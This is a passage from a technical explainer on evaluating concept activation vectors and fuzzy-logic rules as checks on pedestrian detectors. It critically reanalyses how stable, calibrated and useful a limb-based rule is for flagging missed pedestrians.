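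Separability measures how well a concept model distinguishes its concept from the other concepts, using the F1 score averaged over 15 training runs. Consistency is the average cosine similarity between the vectors from all pairs of runs. The two are multiplied, so a concept model scores well only if it is both accurate and repeatable.

They tested three object detectors (YOLOv5s, Faster R-CNN and SSD) and three image classifiers (ResNet50, SqueezeNet and EfficientNet-B0). For the detectors, they used the ICE method to find image patches of heads, torsos and legs, and pasted them onto random noise. The classifiers had to distinguish stripes, zigzags and dots. In each network, they compared vectors with one weight per channel, one weight per position, and one weight for every activation. These are the results for the earliest of the ten layers they tested in YOLOv5s:

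| Weights | Consistency | Separability | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per channel | 0.977 | 0.749 | 0.732 |
| One per position | 0.522 | 0.427 | 0.223 |
| One per activation | 0.346 | 0.576 | 0.199 |

Using one weight per channel gave the most stable vectors in all six networks, with best stability values between 0.876 and 0.915. Using the full set of weights sometimes separated the concepts better, as in ResNet50, but the vectors changed more from run to run. Using one weight per position did worst because it discards the channels, which carry most of the information about what is in the image. The researchers recommend at least 40 to 60 examples per concept. Using 80 usually added little.

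This supports using one weight per channel for the limb rule. It is weaker evidence of alignment, because the tests compared heads with torsos and legs on a background of noise, which contained no pavement that a model could learn instead. Consistency across runs does not establish alignment either, since a model that detected the sky every time would also be consistent.

### Does the network use the concept?

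Whether the network needs to use a concept depends on what the rule is for. A monitor that flags legs without a person needs only a "leg" model that detects legs accurately. It may work better if the detector makes little use of legs, since the leg model and the detector are then less likely to fail together. But if engineers want to show that a network recognises stop signs by their colour and shape, they need evidence that redness and eight-sidedness affect its output.

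The usual evidence is the sensitivity score behind TCAV, which measures the effect of a tiny step along the concept vector v:

S = g · v

Here g is the gradient, which lists how much the output changes with each activation. Mikriukov and colleagues adapted the score to object detectors by calculating it for one bounding box at a time, using the gradient of that box's class score. For a missed pedestrian, they pick the raw box that best overlaps the pedestrian's location, because the detector often produces such a box and then removes it in the clean-up step. An engineer can then check whether leg features raised that box's "person" score.

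Gradients can change sharply with tiny changes in the image. To measure the effect, Mikriukov and colleagues compared ordinary gradients with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 copies of the image with added noise. The sign of the sensitivity score agreed in at least 90% of cases in every layer tested in ResNet50 and YOLOv5s. The score's size changed by up to 31% in early layers and by less than 1% in the last layer of ResNet50. SmoothGrad takes over 50 times as much computation, so they recommend it only for early layers.

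#### Scores close to zero

TCAV uses only the sign of S. If a concept hardly matters, S is close to zero and a slightly different concept vector can flip its sign. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* shows that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random comparison images. The variance of the TCAV score often stops falling, however, because the sign keeps flipping for images with S near zero. One run might give 0.7 and the next 0.5, changing the conclusion from "the concept helps" to "the concept has no effect".

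The paper recommends splitting the random images among several runs and averaging the scores. *α-TCAV* instead recommends training one vector on all of the images and replacing the yes-or-no count with Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply it rises. With α = 10, a sensitivity of 0.5 counts as almost exactly 1, while a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.54, close to the undecided value of 0.5. This second approach seems better suited to a safety check, where the score should reflect doubt about a result. Neither approach can correct a vector that represents something other than the intended concept.

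#### Concepts that come in pairs

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, show that a concept can get a high score because it occurs together with another concept. They used artificial images of coloured shapes, so they could control which concepts occurred together. In one version of the data, only triangles could be red. They trained a network on it and tested the class "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. "Red" still got a high TCAV score. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably did not rely on red. When red was equally common in all shapes, the high score disappeared.

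For example, suppose the class score rises only in the "triangle" direction, (1, 0), and the vector trained for "red" is (0.3, 0.95) because red things in the training data were always triangles. The sensitivity to "red" is then S = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.3. This is positive for every image, so the TCAV score for "red" is 1, the maximum, even though the class score does not depend on colour.

Concept models for "red" and "octagonal" can be hard to tell apart, because almost every octagon on the road is a red stop sign. If their vectors are nearly the same, a rule that requires both concepts effectively tests only one. Computing the cosine similarity between the vectors can reveal this, and adding examples of red cars and repainted octagonal signs to the training data may separate them.

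The choice of negative examples can also change what a vector means. Nicolson and colleagues trained models for medical concepts, such as "regular streaks", on skin photographs. Accuracy was only 50–65% with random images as negatives, and rose to 60–75% with images in which a doctor had marked the feature as absent. But with the doctor-marked negatives, the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, were often each other's closest match, probably because they had the same negatives. The researchers concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts.

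#### Different layers, different answers

Suppose f is the part of a network between two layers, and v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for one concept in these layers. They mean the same thing to the network if adding v₁ in the earlier layer has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, the equation f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ can hold for all activations a only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats with period v₁. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. In ResNet50, even a v₂ optimised to satisfy the equation left an error.

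TCAV scores can disagree between layers. In the coloured-shapes network, the score for "cross" suggested a positive influence on one class in the third block and a negative influence in the fourth, although the concept models were over 93% accurate in every layer. Such even splits between layers were rare, occurring in 5.5% of all concept-class combinations for the shapes network and 2.1% for ResNet50. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw a similar effect with "dog" in ResNet50. Moving towards "dog" raised the score of dog breeds about 70% of the time in the layer they used, but several other late layers showed no clear effect.

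#### Concepts tied to a place

When Nicolson and colleagues trained a vector only on images with stripes on the left, it represented "stripes on the left". They detect this position dependence by calculating the length of the vector's part at each grid position. If the lengths vary a lot, the vector favours some positions. Position dependence can be useful. For a class defined as "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for stripes on the left had high TCAV scores and those for stripes on the right mostly did not, which showed that the network treated the two sides differently. In a "leg" model with separate weights per position, it would be a fault, since pedestrians can appear anywhere. Using the same weights at every position rules it out in the concept model, though not in the detector.

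#### Changing the activations or the image

Sensitivity scores describe the effect of an infinitely small step, whereas an intervention makes a finite change to the activations, for instance by adding a multiple of the "leg" vector or removing the part along it, and then runs the rest of the network. If removing the leg part lowers the "person" confidence, the output depends on that direction. Mikriukov and colleagues describe one such method, which replaces the gradient with the average change in output over steps of different sizes.

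Interventions give stronger evidence than gradients, but share some of their weaknesses. If the vector mixes legs with pavement, removing it removes both. A large step can also produce activations that no real photograph would cause, and the network's reaction to them may be a poor guide to its behaviour in normal driving. Nicolson and colleagues scaled their vectors down to avoid this. Editing the image instead, for example by painting a stop sign blue, avoids the concept vector. It tests whether colour matters to the network, but not whether the "red" model detects red.

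### Examples that someone has altered

Concept tools can also be manipulated. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that small changes to the images that define a concept can make it seem important when it is not, or the reverse, without any change to the network. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, found that the choice of negative examples, which is rather arbitrary, can also strongly affect the vector. *GCAV* (2025) combines the vectors from several layers, and in a case study with zebras and dots its scores resisted such an attack better than ordinary TCAV scores. A car maker should still protect the concept images as carefully as the detector's own training data.

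### Tests to run before writing the rule

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that no standard method exists for checking alignment, so engineers have to choose their own pass marks. For the "leg" model, a reasonable set of tests would be:

1. Compare it with a rival trained on its own errors. If the rival finds legs nearly as well, look at the images it learned from and add the misleading ones to the training data as negative examples.

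2. Test it on legs pasted onto many backgrounds, including roads, and on streets with no people. Table legs and trousers in a shop window are useful traps.

3. Train it at least 15 times with different examples and starting weights. Besides comparing the vectors, check whether the same pedestrians pass the rule each time.

4. Compare its vector with those of things that occur alongside legs, such as "shoe", "pavement" and "person". Where two vectors are very similar, find images that contain only one of the two things and test both models on them.

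5. If the rule is meant to show how the detector reaches its answer, measure sensitivity in several layers against random vectors, then confirm the result by changing the activations and by editing images.

6. If the rule is meant for a monitor, measure the model separately on pedestrians that the detector missed. Most labelled legs belong to pedestrians that the detector found, so a good average can hide a "leg" model that fails on the very people the monitor exists to catch.

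## Turning a rule into a number with fuzzy logic

Once the concept models have passed tests like these, engineers can write "heads and limbs belong to a person" in a form that a computer can evaluate. Schwalbe and colleagues state the rule for a single pixel p:

*If an eye, arm, wrist, leg or ankle is at p, then some pixel close to p belongs to a person.*

The eye stands for the head because the concept models cover eyes but not whole heads. The rule is an implication, an if-then statement with a condition before "then" and a conclusion after it. The computer evaluates it at every pixel.

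The condition takes its values from the upscaled maps of the five concept models. The conclusion needs a value for "person" at each pixel, but the detector outputs only boxes. Schwalbe and colleagues therefore assign every pixel inside a box that box's confidence and every other pixel 0.

This conversion is crude because the corners of a box, which usually show pavement, get the same value as the pedestrian's chest. A box also covers anyone else inside it. Suppose the detector finds an adult, but its clean-up step deletes the box of a child standing half behind her. If the child's legs lie within the adult's box, the rule holds at every pixel of the legs. The check can reveal a missed pedestrian only if their limbs extend outside the other boxes.

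### "And", "or" and "if … then" between 0 and 1

In Boolean logic, every statement is either true or false, so a short table can define each connective. Fuzzy logic needs functions that also accept values in between, such as 0.8. The function for "and" has to be a t-norm: the order and grouping of the inputs do not matter, raising an input never lowers the result, and joining a statement with a completely true one leaves its value unchanged. Many functions meet these conditions, but the three in the table below are the usual choices, and every continuous t-norm can be built from them.

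"Not a" is 1 − a in all three logics. "Or" then follows from "and", because "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)". For "if a then b" there are two constructions:

- The strong implication reads it as "not a, or b".
- The residuated implication is the largest value z for which "a and z" does not exceed b. In product logic this requires a · z ≤ b, so z is b/a, capped at 1.

| Logic | a and b | a or b | Strong implication | Residuated implication |
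|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | the same |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 1 if a ≤ b, otherwise b |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a + a · b | min(1, b/a) |
| Boolean, after rounding at a threshold | 1 if both are 1 | 1 if either is 1 | 0 if a = 1 and b = 0, otherwise 1 | the same |

Suppose the concept models give "body part" a score of 0.8 at some pixel, but the detector gives "person" only 0.3. At a pixel on an empty patch of road, the two scores might be 0.02 and 0.001. The next table gives the truth value of the rule at both pixels, taking "close to p" to mean p itself. The last column shows the result of joining five weak body-part scores of 0.15 with "or".

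| Logic | 0.8 and 0.3, strong | 0.8 and 0.3, residuated | 0.02 and 0.001, strong | 0.02 and 0.001, residuated | Five scores of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Gödel | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 0.15 |
| Product | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| Boolean, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two implications nearly agree at the first pixel but differ widely on the empty road. There, the residuated product implication divides 0.001 by 0.02 and gives 0.05, which looks like a severe violation of the rule although neither network detects anything. Most pixels of a street image are background, where both inputs are tiny and their ratio is mostly noise.

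The strong implication cannot turn a tiny body-part score into a large alarm. A monitor's alarm value is 1 minus the truth value of the rule, and for the strong implication this equals "body part and not person". In product logic, for example, it is a · (1 − b), where a is the body-part score and b is the person score. Since fuzzy "and" never exceeds its smaller input, a body-part score of 0.02 can raise an alarm of at most 0.02. Schwalbe and colleagues found that residuated implications caused many false alarms even after they had set all concept scores below 0.005 to zero, which leaves a score of 0.02 unchanged.

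The strong implication also has a flaw. "If there is a leg, there is a leg" should be completely true, but at a confidence of 0.5 the strong product implication gives it 0.75 and the strong Gödel implication gives it 0.5. The residuated versions always give 1. A pixel where body part and person are both at 0.5 therefore scores below 1 under these two strong implications, even though the two values don't conflict. The strong and residuated constructions coincide only in Łukasiewicz logic, which avoids both problems.

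The five weak scores might come from concept models that each respond slightly to a bare tree trunk. If the detector gives "person" 0.05 there, the alarm is 0.70 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.53 in product logic and 0.15 in Gödel logic. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the first two would falsely report a missed pedestrian. But a real pedestrian in fog could produce the same five scores, and Gödel logic would not raise an alarm.

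Closeness can also be a matter of degree, which helps where the coarse body-part maps extend past the edges of a box. In one version, a pixel 4 pixels away counts as close to degree 0.8, and pixels more than 12 away don't count. Suppose a pixel lies 4 pixels outside a box with confidence 0.9 and has a leg score of 0.6. If only the pixel itself counts, "person" is 0 and the strong product implication gives the rule a value of 0.4. With the graded version, the conclusion is 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.72 and the rule's value is 0.83. This version improved the check but needed a lot of memory, so Schwalbe and colleagues used only the pixel itself in their main experiments.

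### From one pixel to the whole image

The statement about an image is "for all pixels p, the rule holds at p". Logically, "for all" is an "and" over every pixel, and none of the three t-norms works well with that many values. Suppose the rule has the value 0.999 at each of the 160,000 pixels in a 400 by 400 image, the size the study used for Mask R-CNN. The product is practically 0, and the Łukasiewicz result is also 0. The minimum is 0.999, but a single noisy pixel could reduce it to 0.

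Schwalbe and colleagues therefore take the mean, following earlier work. For "there exists" they take the maximum. With the mean, a distant pedestrian who fills 1% of the image would make "there is a person" only 0.01 true. The maximum is also the strictest choice, since every other "there exists" built from a fuzzy "or" gives at least as high a value. The limb rule has "there exists" in its conclusion, so a lower value makes the rule harder to satisfy, which suits a safety check.

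A monitor that judges whole images averages the alarm values within each window of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a head in the test images, and takes the highest average in the image. Checking only whether some pixel breaks the rule would let one stray pixel raise an alarm.

### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A serious problem with averaging over an image is that a rule can score high even when it fails at every pixel where its condition holds. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, of which 100 show the limbs of a pedestrian whom the detector has missed completely. At those 100 pixels the condition is 1 and the conclusion is 0, so the rule has the value 0. At the other 9,900 the condition is 0, so the rule is vacuously true and has the value 1 whatever the conclusion. The mean is 9,900 / 10,000 = 0.99.

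*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) uses the rule "ravens are black" to illustrate the problem. One observer sees a thousand black ravens and one raven that is not black. Another sees the same non-black raven and a thousand things that are neither ravens nor black. The rule gets the same truth value in both cases, although the second observer has seen no raven that fits it.

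In the 2022 pedestrian study, the mean score over all test images was between 0.975 and 0.994 for both detectors in all three fuzzy logics. The detectors are easier to compare by how far their means fall below 1, which in Gödel logic was 0.006 for Mask R-CNN and 0.012 for EfficientDet D1. But under a strong implication, an empty pixel with a body-part score of 0.006 has the value 0.994, so faint background noise in the concept models could produce Mask R-CNN's score even if the detector missed no pedestrians.

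The remedy is to average only over the pixels that matter, which turns the 0.99 above into 0. Schwalbe and colleagues recommend doing this wherever possible. When they searched for odd test images, they left out pixels with an alarm value of 0.001 or less. That also removes pixels where the rule clearly holds, so the score measures how bad the breaches are rather than how common.

Logic Tensor Networks, a framework for combining neural networks with fuzzy rules, use guarded quantifiers to restrict a rule to cases that meet a condition. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, give the example of a rule about piano-playing prodigies that applies only to people under ten. Rinaldi and Serafini (2026), in *sLTN*, also allow a graded guard, which counts each case in proportion to how well it meets the condition.

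For the limb rule, a graded guard would average the "person" values, weighted by the body-part scores. This average can also be too low when many pixels have tiny scores. Suppose one pixel has a leg score of 0.9 inside a box with confidence 0.9, and 99 empty pixels have a leg score of 0.01 and no box. The rule holds, but the weighted average is 0.81 / (0.9 + 0.99) = 0.43, because the 99 tiny weights add up to more than the leg's weight. A fixed cut-off, such as ignoring pixels with a body-part score below 0.5, gives 0.9.

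Another option is to keep all pixels and punish large breaches more. Rinaldi and Serafini use

for all x = 1 − (mean of (1 − x)ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and as p grows it approaches the minimum. The image that scored 0.99 gets 0.90 with p = 2 and 0.37 with p = 10. A larger p makes the score more sensitive to the missed pedestrian, but also to noise.

### Why the confidences have to be calibrated

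All these formulas use the confidences as given. A concept model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the pixels it gives 0.8 show the concept. Without calibration, the rule may combine numbers on different scales. If the arm model gives 0.6 to pixels that show an arm 30% of the time, and the leg model gives 0.5 to pixels that show a leg 70% of the time, the maximum is the arm's score even though the leg is more likely.

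The usual measure is the expected calibration error. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares, in each bin, the average confidence with the share of pixels that show the concept:

expected calibration error = Σ (pixels in bin / all pixels) · |share with the concept − average confidence|

Suppose 900 pixels have an average confidence of 0.02 and 1% of them show a leg, while another 100 pixels have an average confidence of 0.8 and half of them show a leg. The expected calibration error is 0.9 · 0.01 + 0.1 · 0.3 = 0.039. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.3. For body parts, the maximum error is more informative because the many easy background pixels dominate the expected error.

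The training loss strongly affects a concept model's calibration. The class-weighted loss from Net2Vec, for example, can inflate confidence. If legs cover 1% of the pixels and the weights compensate exactly, each leg pixel counts 99 times as much as a background pixel. If pixels with a certain appearance show a leg 10% of the time, a perfectly trained model then gives them a confidence of 99 · 0.1 / (99 · 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.92. When no box covers such a pixel, the limb rule raises a strong alarm, although a calibrated model would have given a confidence of only 0.1. The Dice loss rewards overlap with the labelled area, so it doesn't specifically push the model towards a confidence of 0.6 for pixels that show a leg 60% of the time.

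Schwalbe and colleagues tested a remedy called the Laplace approximation. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights. The Laplace approximation treats the weights as uncertain and describes them with a bell curve centred on the trained values. The curve is wider for weights that the training data hardly constrain, because moving them away from their trained values barely raises the loss.

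The calibrated confidence is the average over all plausible weights. If the score s at a pixel has the variance v, a standard formula for this average is

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−s / √(1 + πv/8)))

With a variance of 4, the formula divides the score by 1.6, so the earlier example with a score of 1.5 falls from 0.82 to 0.72. Pixels unlike those in the training data have a high variance, so they lose the most confidence.

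The method needs a table of how every pair of weights varies together. For a concept model with 256 weights and an offset, this table has about 66,000 entries, which is easy to store. For a detector with tens of millions of weights, it would be impractical to store.

The table gives the maximum calibration error on Mask R-CNN, averaged over the five body parts.

| Training loss | Before calibration | After calibration |
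|---|---|---|
| Unweighted cross-entropy | 0.146 | 0.140 |
| Dice | 0.621 | 0.451 |
| Class-weighted cross-entropy | 0.879 | 0.772 |

The choice of loss mattered far more than the calibration afterwards. Before calibration, the Dice models had an expected error of only 0.010 even though their confidence was off by 0.62 in the worst bin, so a low expected error can be misleading.

Cross-entropy produces low confidences for small concepts, but they are in the right order. At a cut-off of 0.5, cross-entropy averages an IoU of 0.24 over the five body parts, against 0.26 for Dice. With the best cut-off for each model, cross-entropy reaches 0.30 and Dice 0.27. A fuzzy rule can benefit from this ordering because it uses the confidences directly and needs no cut-off for the concepts.

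Calibrating the cross-entropy models helped slightly in finding the detectors' errors. It also slightly lowered the average truth value of the rule in most settings, for instance from 0.981 to 0.975 for EfficientDet D1 in Łukasiewicz logic. Schwalbe and colleagues calibrated only the concept models, but the "person" values are also miscalibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 for Mask R-CNN and 0.071 for EfficientDet D1.

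### Degree of truth or probability?

Fuzzy logic was made for vague words such as "tall". A man of 1.80 metres may be tall to degree 0.7, and measuring him again will not change that. A confidence of 0.7 for "leg", by contrast, mostly means that the model is unsure whether there is a leg at that pixel, a question with a definite answer. Badreddine and colleagues describe a truth value as the system's "degree of confidence in the truth" of a statement. Some real vagueness remains, for example where a grid position covers 32 by 32 pixels and a leg fills a third of them.

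The difference matters when a rule combines statements. In fuzzy logic, the value of "a and b" depends only on the values of a and b, which is not true of probabilities. If "leg" has probability 0.6, then "leg and no leg" has probability 0. Łukasiewicz logic also gives 0, but product logic gives 0.24 and Gödel logic gives 0.4.

If two concepts have probabilities a and b, the probability that both are present is at most the smaller of the two. It is at least a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative, because otherwise the probability that at least one is present would exceed 1. The upper limit is the Gödel version of "and", the lower limit is the Łukasiewicz version, and the product is the value for independent concepts. The same holds for the strong implication. In the worked example, with confidences of 0.8 and 0.3, the probability that the rule holds is at least 0.30 and at most 0.50, and it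 is 0.44 if the two concepts are independent.

The concepts in a safety rule are rarely independent. For the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign", suppose a network assigns 0.7 to each of the two properties and 0.1 to "stop sign". Because the two properties usually occur together, the probability of both is close to 0.7. Product logic gives the condition 0.49 and the rule 1 − 0.49 · 0.9 = 0.56. Gödel logic gives the condition 0.7 and the rule 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.5, the network would pass under product logic despite overlooking the sign.

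With "or", the product has the opposite fault of counting the same evidence twice. Nearly every wrist pixel is also an arm pixel, so the probability of "arm or wrist" is about that of "arm" alone, and the maximum is right. An eye and an ankle hardly ever share a pixel, so their probabilities can be added. One could therefore take the maximum within each related pair and add the results. For the five scores of 0.15, this gives 0.45, between the Gödel and product results.

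Van Krieken and colleagues suggest that logics built on probability may suit neural classifiers better than fuzzy logic. The computation needed for exact results can grow exponentially with the number of statements, but this would be manageable for five body parts at one pixel, which have only 32 combinations. Someone would still have to estimate how often each combination occurs, and five separately trained concept models do not provide that.

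### Why operators that suit checking may suit training badly

Researchers also use such rules to train networks, by including a rule's truth value in the quantity that training is meant to increase. Checking a network requires only the truth value, but training also requires its gradient, which is how much the value would change if each input changed slightly. Van Krieken and colleagues found that many well-known fuzzy operators have gradients that are nearly useless for learning.

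When the minimum is used for "for all", only the worst case gets a gradient. In an image of 160,000 pixels, the other 159,999 contribute nothing to learning, and the worst case may be a genuine exception, such as a raven painted red. The Łukasiewicz version has a gradient only when nearly every input is close to 1. For ten inputs, only one in about 3.6 million possible combinations produces a gradient.

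The table shows how strongly each implication pushes "person" up and "body part" down, at the missed pedestrian and on the empty road.

| Implication | Missed pedestrian (0.8 and 0.3): person up / body part down | Empty road (0.02 and 0.001): person up / body part down |
|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Gödel, strong | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Gödel, residuated | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Product, strong | 0.8 / 0.7 | 0.02 / 1 |
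| Product, residuated | 1.25 / 0.47 | 50 / 2.5 |

The residuated product implication pushes the detector towards "person" 40 times harder on the empty road than at the pedestrian. The strong product implication concentrates that push at the missed pedestrian, but it also lowers "body part" there almost as strongly as it raises "person". Training can therefore satisfy the rule partly by making the detector worse at recognising the leg. In an example from Van Krieken and colleagues, training may move an object's scores from 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" to 0.3 and 1.

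Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, tested the implications on handwritten digits. The network had labels for 1% of the images, plus rules such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit". Without the rules, it classified 95.0% of the test images correctly. Adding the rules raised accuracy to 97.0% with the Łukasiewicz implication, 96.9% with the strong product implication and 96.1% with the strong Gödel implication, but lowered it to 94.0% with the residuated product implication and 90.6% with the residuated Gödel implication.

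In the companion experiments, mixing operators from different logics gave the best results, but the mixtures were sensitive to the choice of operators. In one mixture, replacing only the Łukasiewicz "and" and "or" with the product versions cut accuracy from 97.0% to 20.3%, although a system built entirely from product operators reached 96.1% on the same task. Mixing also breaks the usual laws of logic, so two ways of writing the same rule can get different truth values. That may be acceptable in training, where only the resulting network matters, but in a check, a detector could pass or fail depending on how the rule was written.

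Recent software for Logic Tensor Networks treats the two purposes separately. For training, Rinaldi and Serafini provide the product "and" and "or", the mean with p = 2 and, surprisingly, the residuated product implication as defaults. They shift the implication's inputs slightly away from 0 to prevent division by zero. At a body-part score of 0.02, though, a small shift would leave the push on "person" close to 50. The digit experiments are evidence against using this implication, but they cover only one small task and don't establish what works for a road detector.

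For evaluation, Rinaldi and Serafini offer a second set of operators with the minimum, the maximum and the residuated Gödel implication. These operators reproduce Boolean logic when all values are 0 or 1. They would be a bad choice for the limb rule on graded confidences, because the one empty pixel with confidences of 0.02 and 0.001 would reduce the whole image's score to 0.001.

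## How well the check finds a detector's errors

A low score from the limb rule is useful only if the detector has made a mistake there. Schwalbe and colleagues tested this on two already trained detectors, Mask R-CNN and EfficientDet D1. They used the scores to compare the detectors, pick out odd test images, and raise alarms about missed people.

### Two detectors and 2,693 photographs

Both detectors were trained on the MS COCO training photographs. Schwalbe and colleagues trained the concept models for eye, arm, wrist, leg and ankle on the same photographs and ran the tests on 2,693 images from the validation set. Exactly that many of the set's 5,000 images contain a labelled person, so the test apparently included no scenes without people. It therefore doesn't measure how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on an empty road.

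Mask R-CNN received images of 400 by 400 pixels. EfficientDet D1, a network about a third the size, received images of 640 by 640 pixels. Mask R-CNN was the better detector. Its "person" areas had an IoU of 0.81 with the labelled ones, compared with 0.68 for EfficientDet D1.

It also gave better concept models. The IoU values reported earlier for the five body parts used the best cut-off for each model. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5 they are lower:

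| Body part | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.424 | 0.296 |
| Leg | 0.264 | 0.246 |
| Arm | 0.254 | 0.242 |
| Ankle | 0.132 | 0.059 |
| Wrist | 0.119 | 0.069 |

Rounding every confidence to yes or no at 0.5 affects ankles and wrists the most. Their models seldom reach that threshold, so a check that rounds this way would make little use of them.

### Comparing the two detectors

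The rule is vacuously true on empty pixels, so both detectors have average truth values close to 1, and they differ clearly only in how far they fall short of 1. In Łukasiewicz logic without calibration, the shortfall is 0.008 for Mask R-CNN and 0.019 for EfficientDet D1. EfficientDet D1 did worse in every variant of the rule that Schwalbe and colleagues tried.

The ranking of the two detectors matches the one from the labels, but this would happen half the time by chance. The score also mixes the quality of the detector with that of the concept models. If a network's "leg" model never responds, the rule's condition is never true, and the network gets a perfect score. Before comparing two detectors this way, an engineer should confirm that their concept models are about equally good, which was not the case here.

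### What counted as an error

The pixel alarm goes off wherever 1 minus the rule's truth value reaches a threshold. Schwalbe and colleagues count an alarm as correct if the pixel lies inside a labelled person's box and the detector's confidence for "person" there is at most 0.5.

The AUC of this pixel alarm was 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and 0.84 to 0.85 for EfficientDet D1. This means a randomly chosen missed pixel had a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen other pixel about five times out of six. Many of the other pixels are plain background, which raises the AUC because it is easy to rank low. But the labelled boxes include torsos and bits of pavement, where no concept model should respond, so even a perfect limb check would leave many pixels counted as missed without an alarm.

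The image alarm is the highest average in any window of 33 by 33 pixels, and Schwalbe and colleagues used the same windows to decide which images really contained an error. An image counted as faulty if missed pixels filled at least half of some window. The size of the window matters a great deal:

| Window (pixels) | Share of images that count as faulty |
|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | 95.0% |
| 5 by 5 | 84.4% |
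| 9 by 9 | 70.3% |
| 17 by 17 | 49.1% |
| 33 by 33 | 27.7% |

Nearly every image has some missed pixels, because a reported box hardly ever matches the labelled one exactly. The 33-pixel window removes most, but not all, of these trivial cases. Suppose a pedestrian's labelled box is 60 pixels wide and 150 high, and the reported box stops 17 pixels short on one side. The IoU is 43/60 = 0.72, so the detector has found her by the usual count. But the image still counts as faulty, because a window over the gap contains 17 · 33 = 561 missed pixels out of 1,089, which is more than half. A completely missed person whose box measures 15 by 34 pixels does not count, because the box fills less than half of any window.

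The image-level results below therefore concern missed areas, some of which belong to people the detector did find. For a planning module, missing part of a person is a very different error from missing the person entirely.

### Comparison with an alarm that never stops

The study reports F-scores for the image alarm, and some of them are very high. To judge them, it helps to know what a useless monitor would get. A monitor that raises the alarm on every image catches every error, so its recall is 1 and its precision is the share q of faulty images. Its F-score is then

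Fβ = (1 + β²) · q / (β² · q + 1)

With q = 0.277, this gives 0.43 for F1, 0.975 for F10, which strongly favours recall, and 0.28 for F0.1, which strongly favours precision.

The table compares these values with the reported ones. "Best" means the threshold that gave the highest score on the test images, so a threshold chosen in advance could not score higher on them. The two rows marked "always on" are calculated, and the one for EfficientDet D1 depends on an assumption explained below.

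| Monitor | AUC | F1 at threshold 0.5 | Best F1 | Best F0.1 | Best F10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, Boolean | 0.619 | 0.146 | 0.455 | 0.421 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, product, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.243 | 0.465 | 0.470 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.632 | 0.295 | 0.461 | 0.492 | 0.975 |
| Mask R-CNN, always on | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.975 |
| EfficientDet D1, Boolean | 0.671 | 0.421 | 0.749 | 0.899 | 0.993 |
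| EfficientDet D1, product, calibrated | 0.696 | 0.523 | 0.753 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| EfficientDet D1, Łukasiewicz, calibrated | 0.695 | 0.592 | 0.755 | 0.899 | 0.993 |
| EfficientDet D1, always on | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.993 |

For Mask R-CNN, the best F10 is 0.975, the same as for a useless monitor that is always on. Setting the threshold to 0 turns any monitor into one that is always on, so the best F10 can never be lower than this. The best F1 is 0.46 to 0.47, only slightly better than the always-on monitor's 0.43.

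The comparison for EfficientDet D1 is an inference because the study reports only one share of faulty images, 27.7%, without specifying the detector. That share fits the Mask R-CNN figures but must be too low for EfficientDet D1. An F10 of 0.993 requires a threshold at which the monitor catches at least 99% of the faulty images and at least 57% of its alarms are correct. If only 27.7% of the images were faulty, such a monitor would have an AUC of at least 0.70, which none of the EfficientDet versions reaches.

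A monitor that flags every image has an F10 of 0.993 when about 58% of the images are faulty. Its F1 would be about 0.74, close to the reported 0.75. A share near 58% is plausible because EfficientDet D1 is the weaker detector and its images were larger. If the evaluation used each detector's own image size, a 33-pixel window on a 640-pixel image corresponds to about 21 pixels on a 400-pixel one, and the share of faulty images rises quickly as the window shrinks. A somewhat lower share is also possible, in which case the monitor would compare better with one that flags every image.

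Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that their rule recovered most errors of EfficientDet D1, citing a recall of at least 0.98 at a precision of at least 0.60. If the detector made errors on 58% of the images, a monitor with exactly these values would flag about 95% of all images, including about 90% of those without an error, so a car that slowed down at each alarm would be slowing down almost all the time.

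### Where the image alarm adds information

The monitor's AUC of 0.62 to 0.70 is still better than the 0.5 an always-on alarm would get, whatever the share of faulty images. An AUC in this range means that a randomly chosen faulty image has a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen good one roughly two times out of three.

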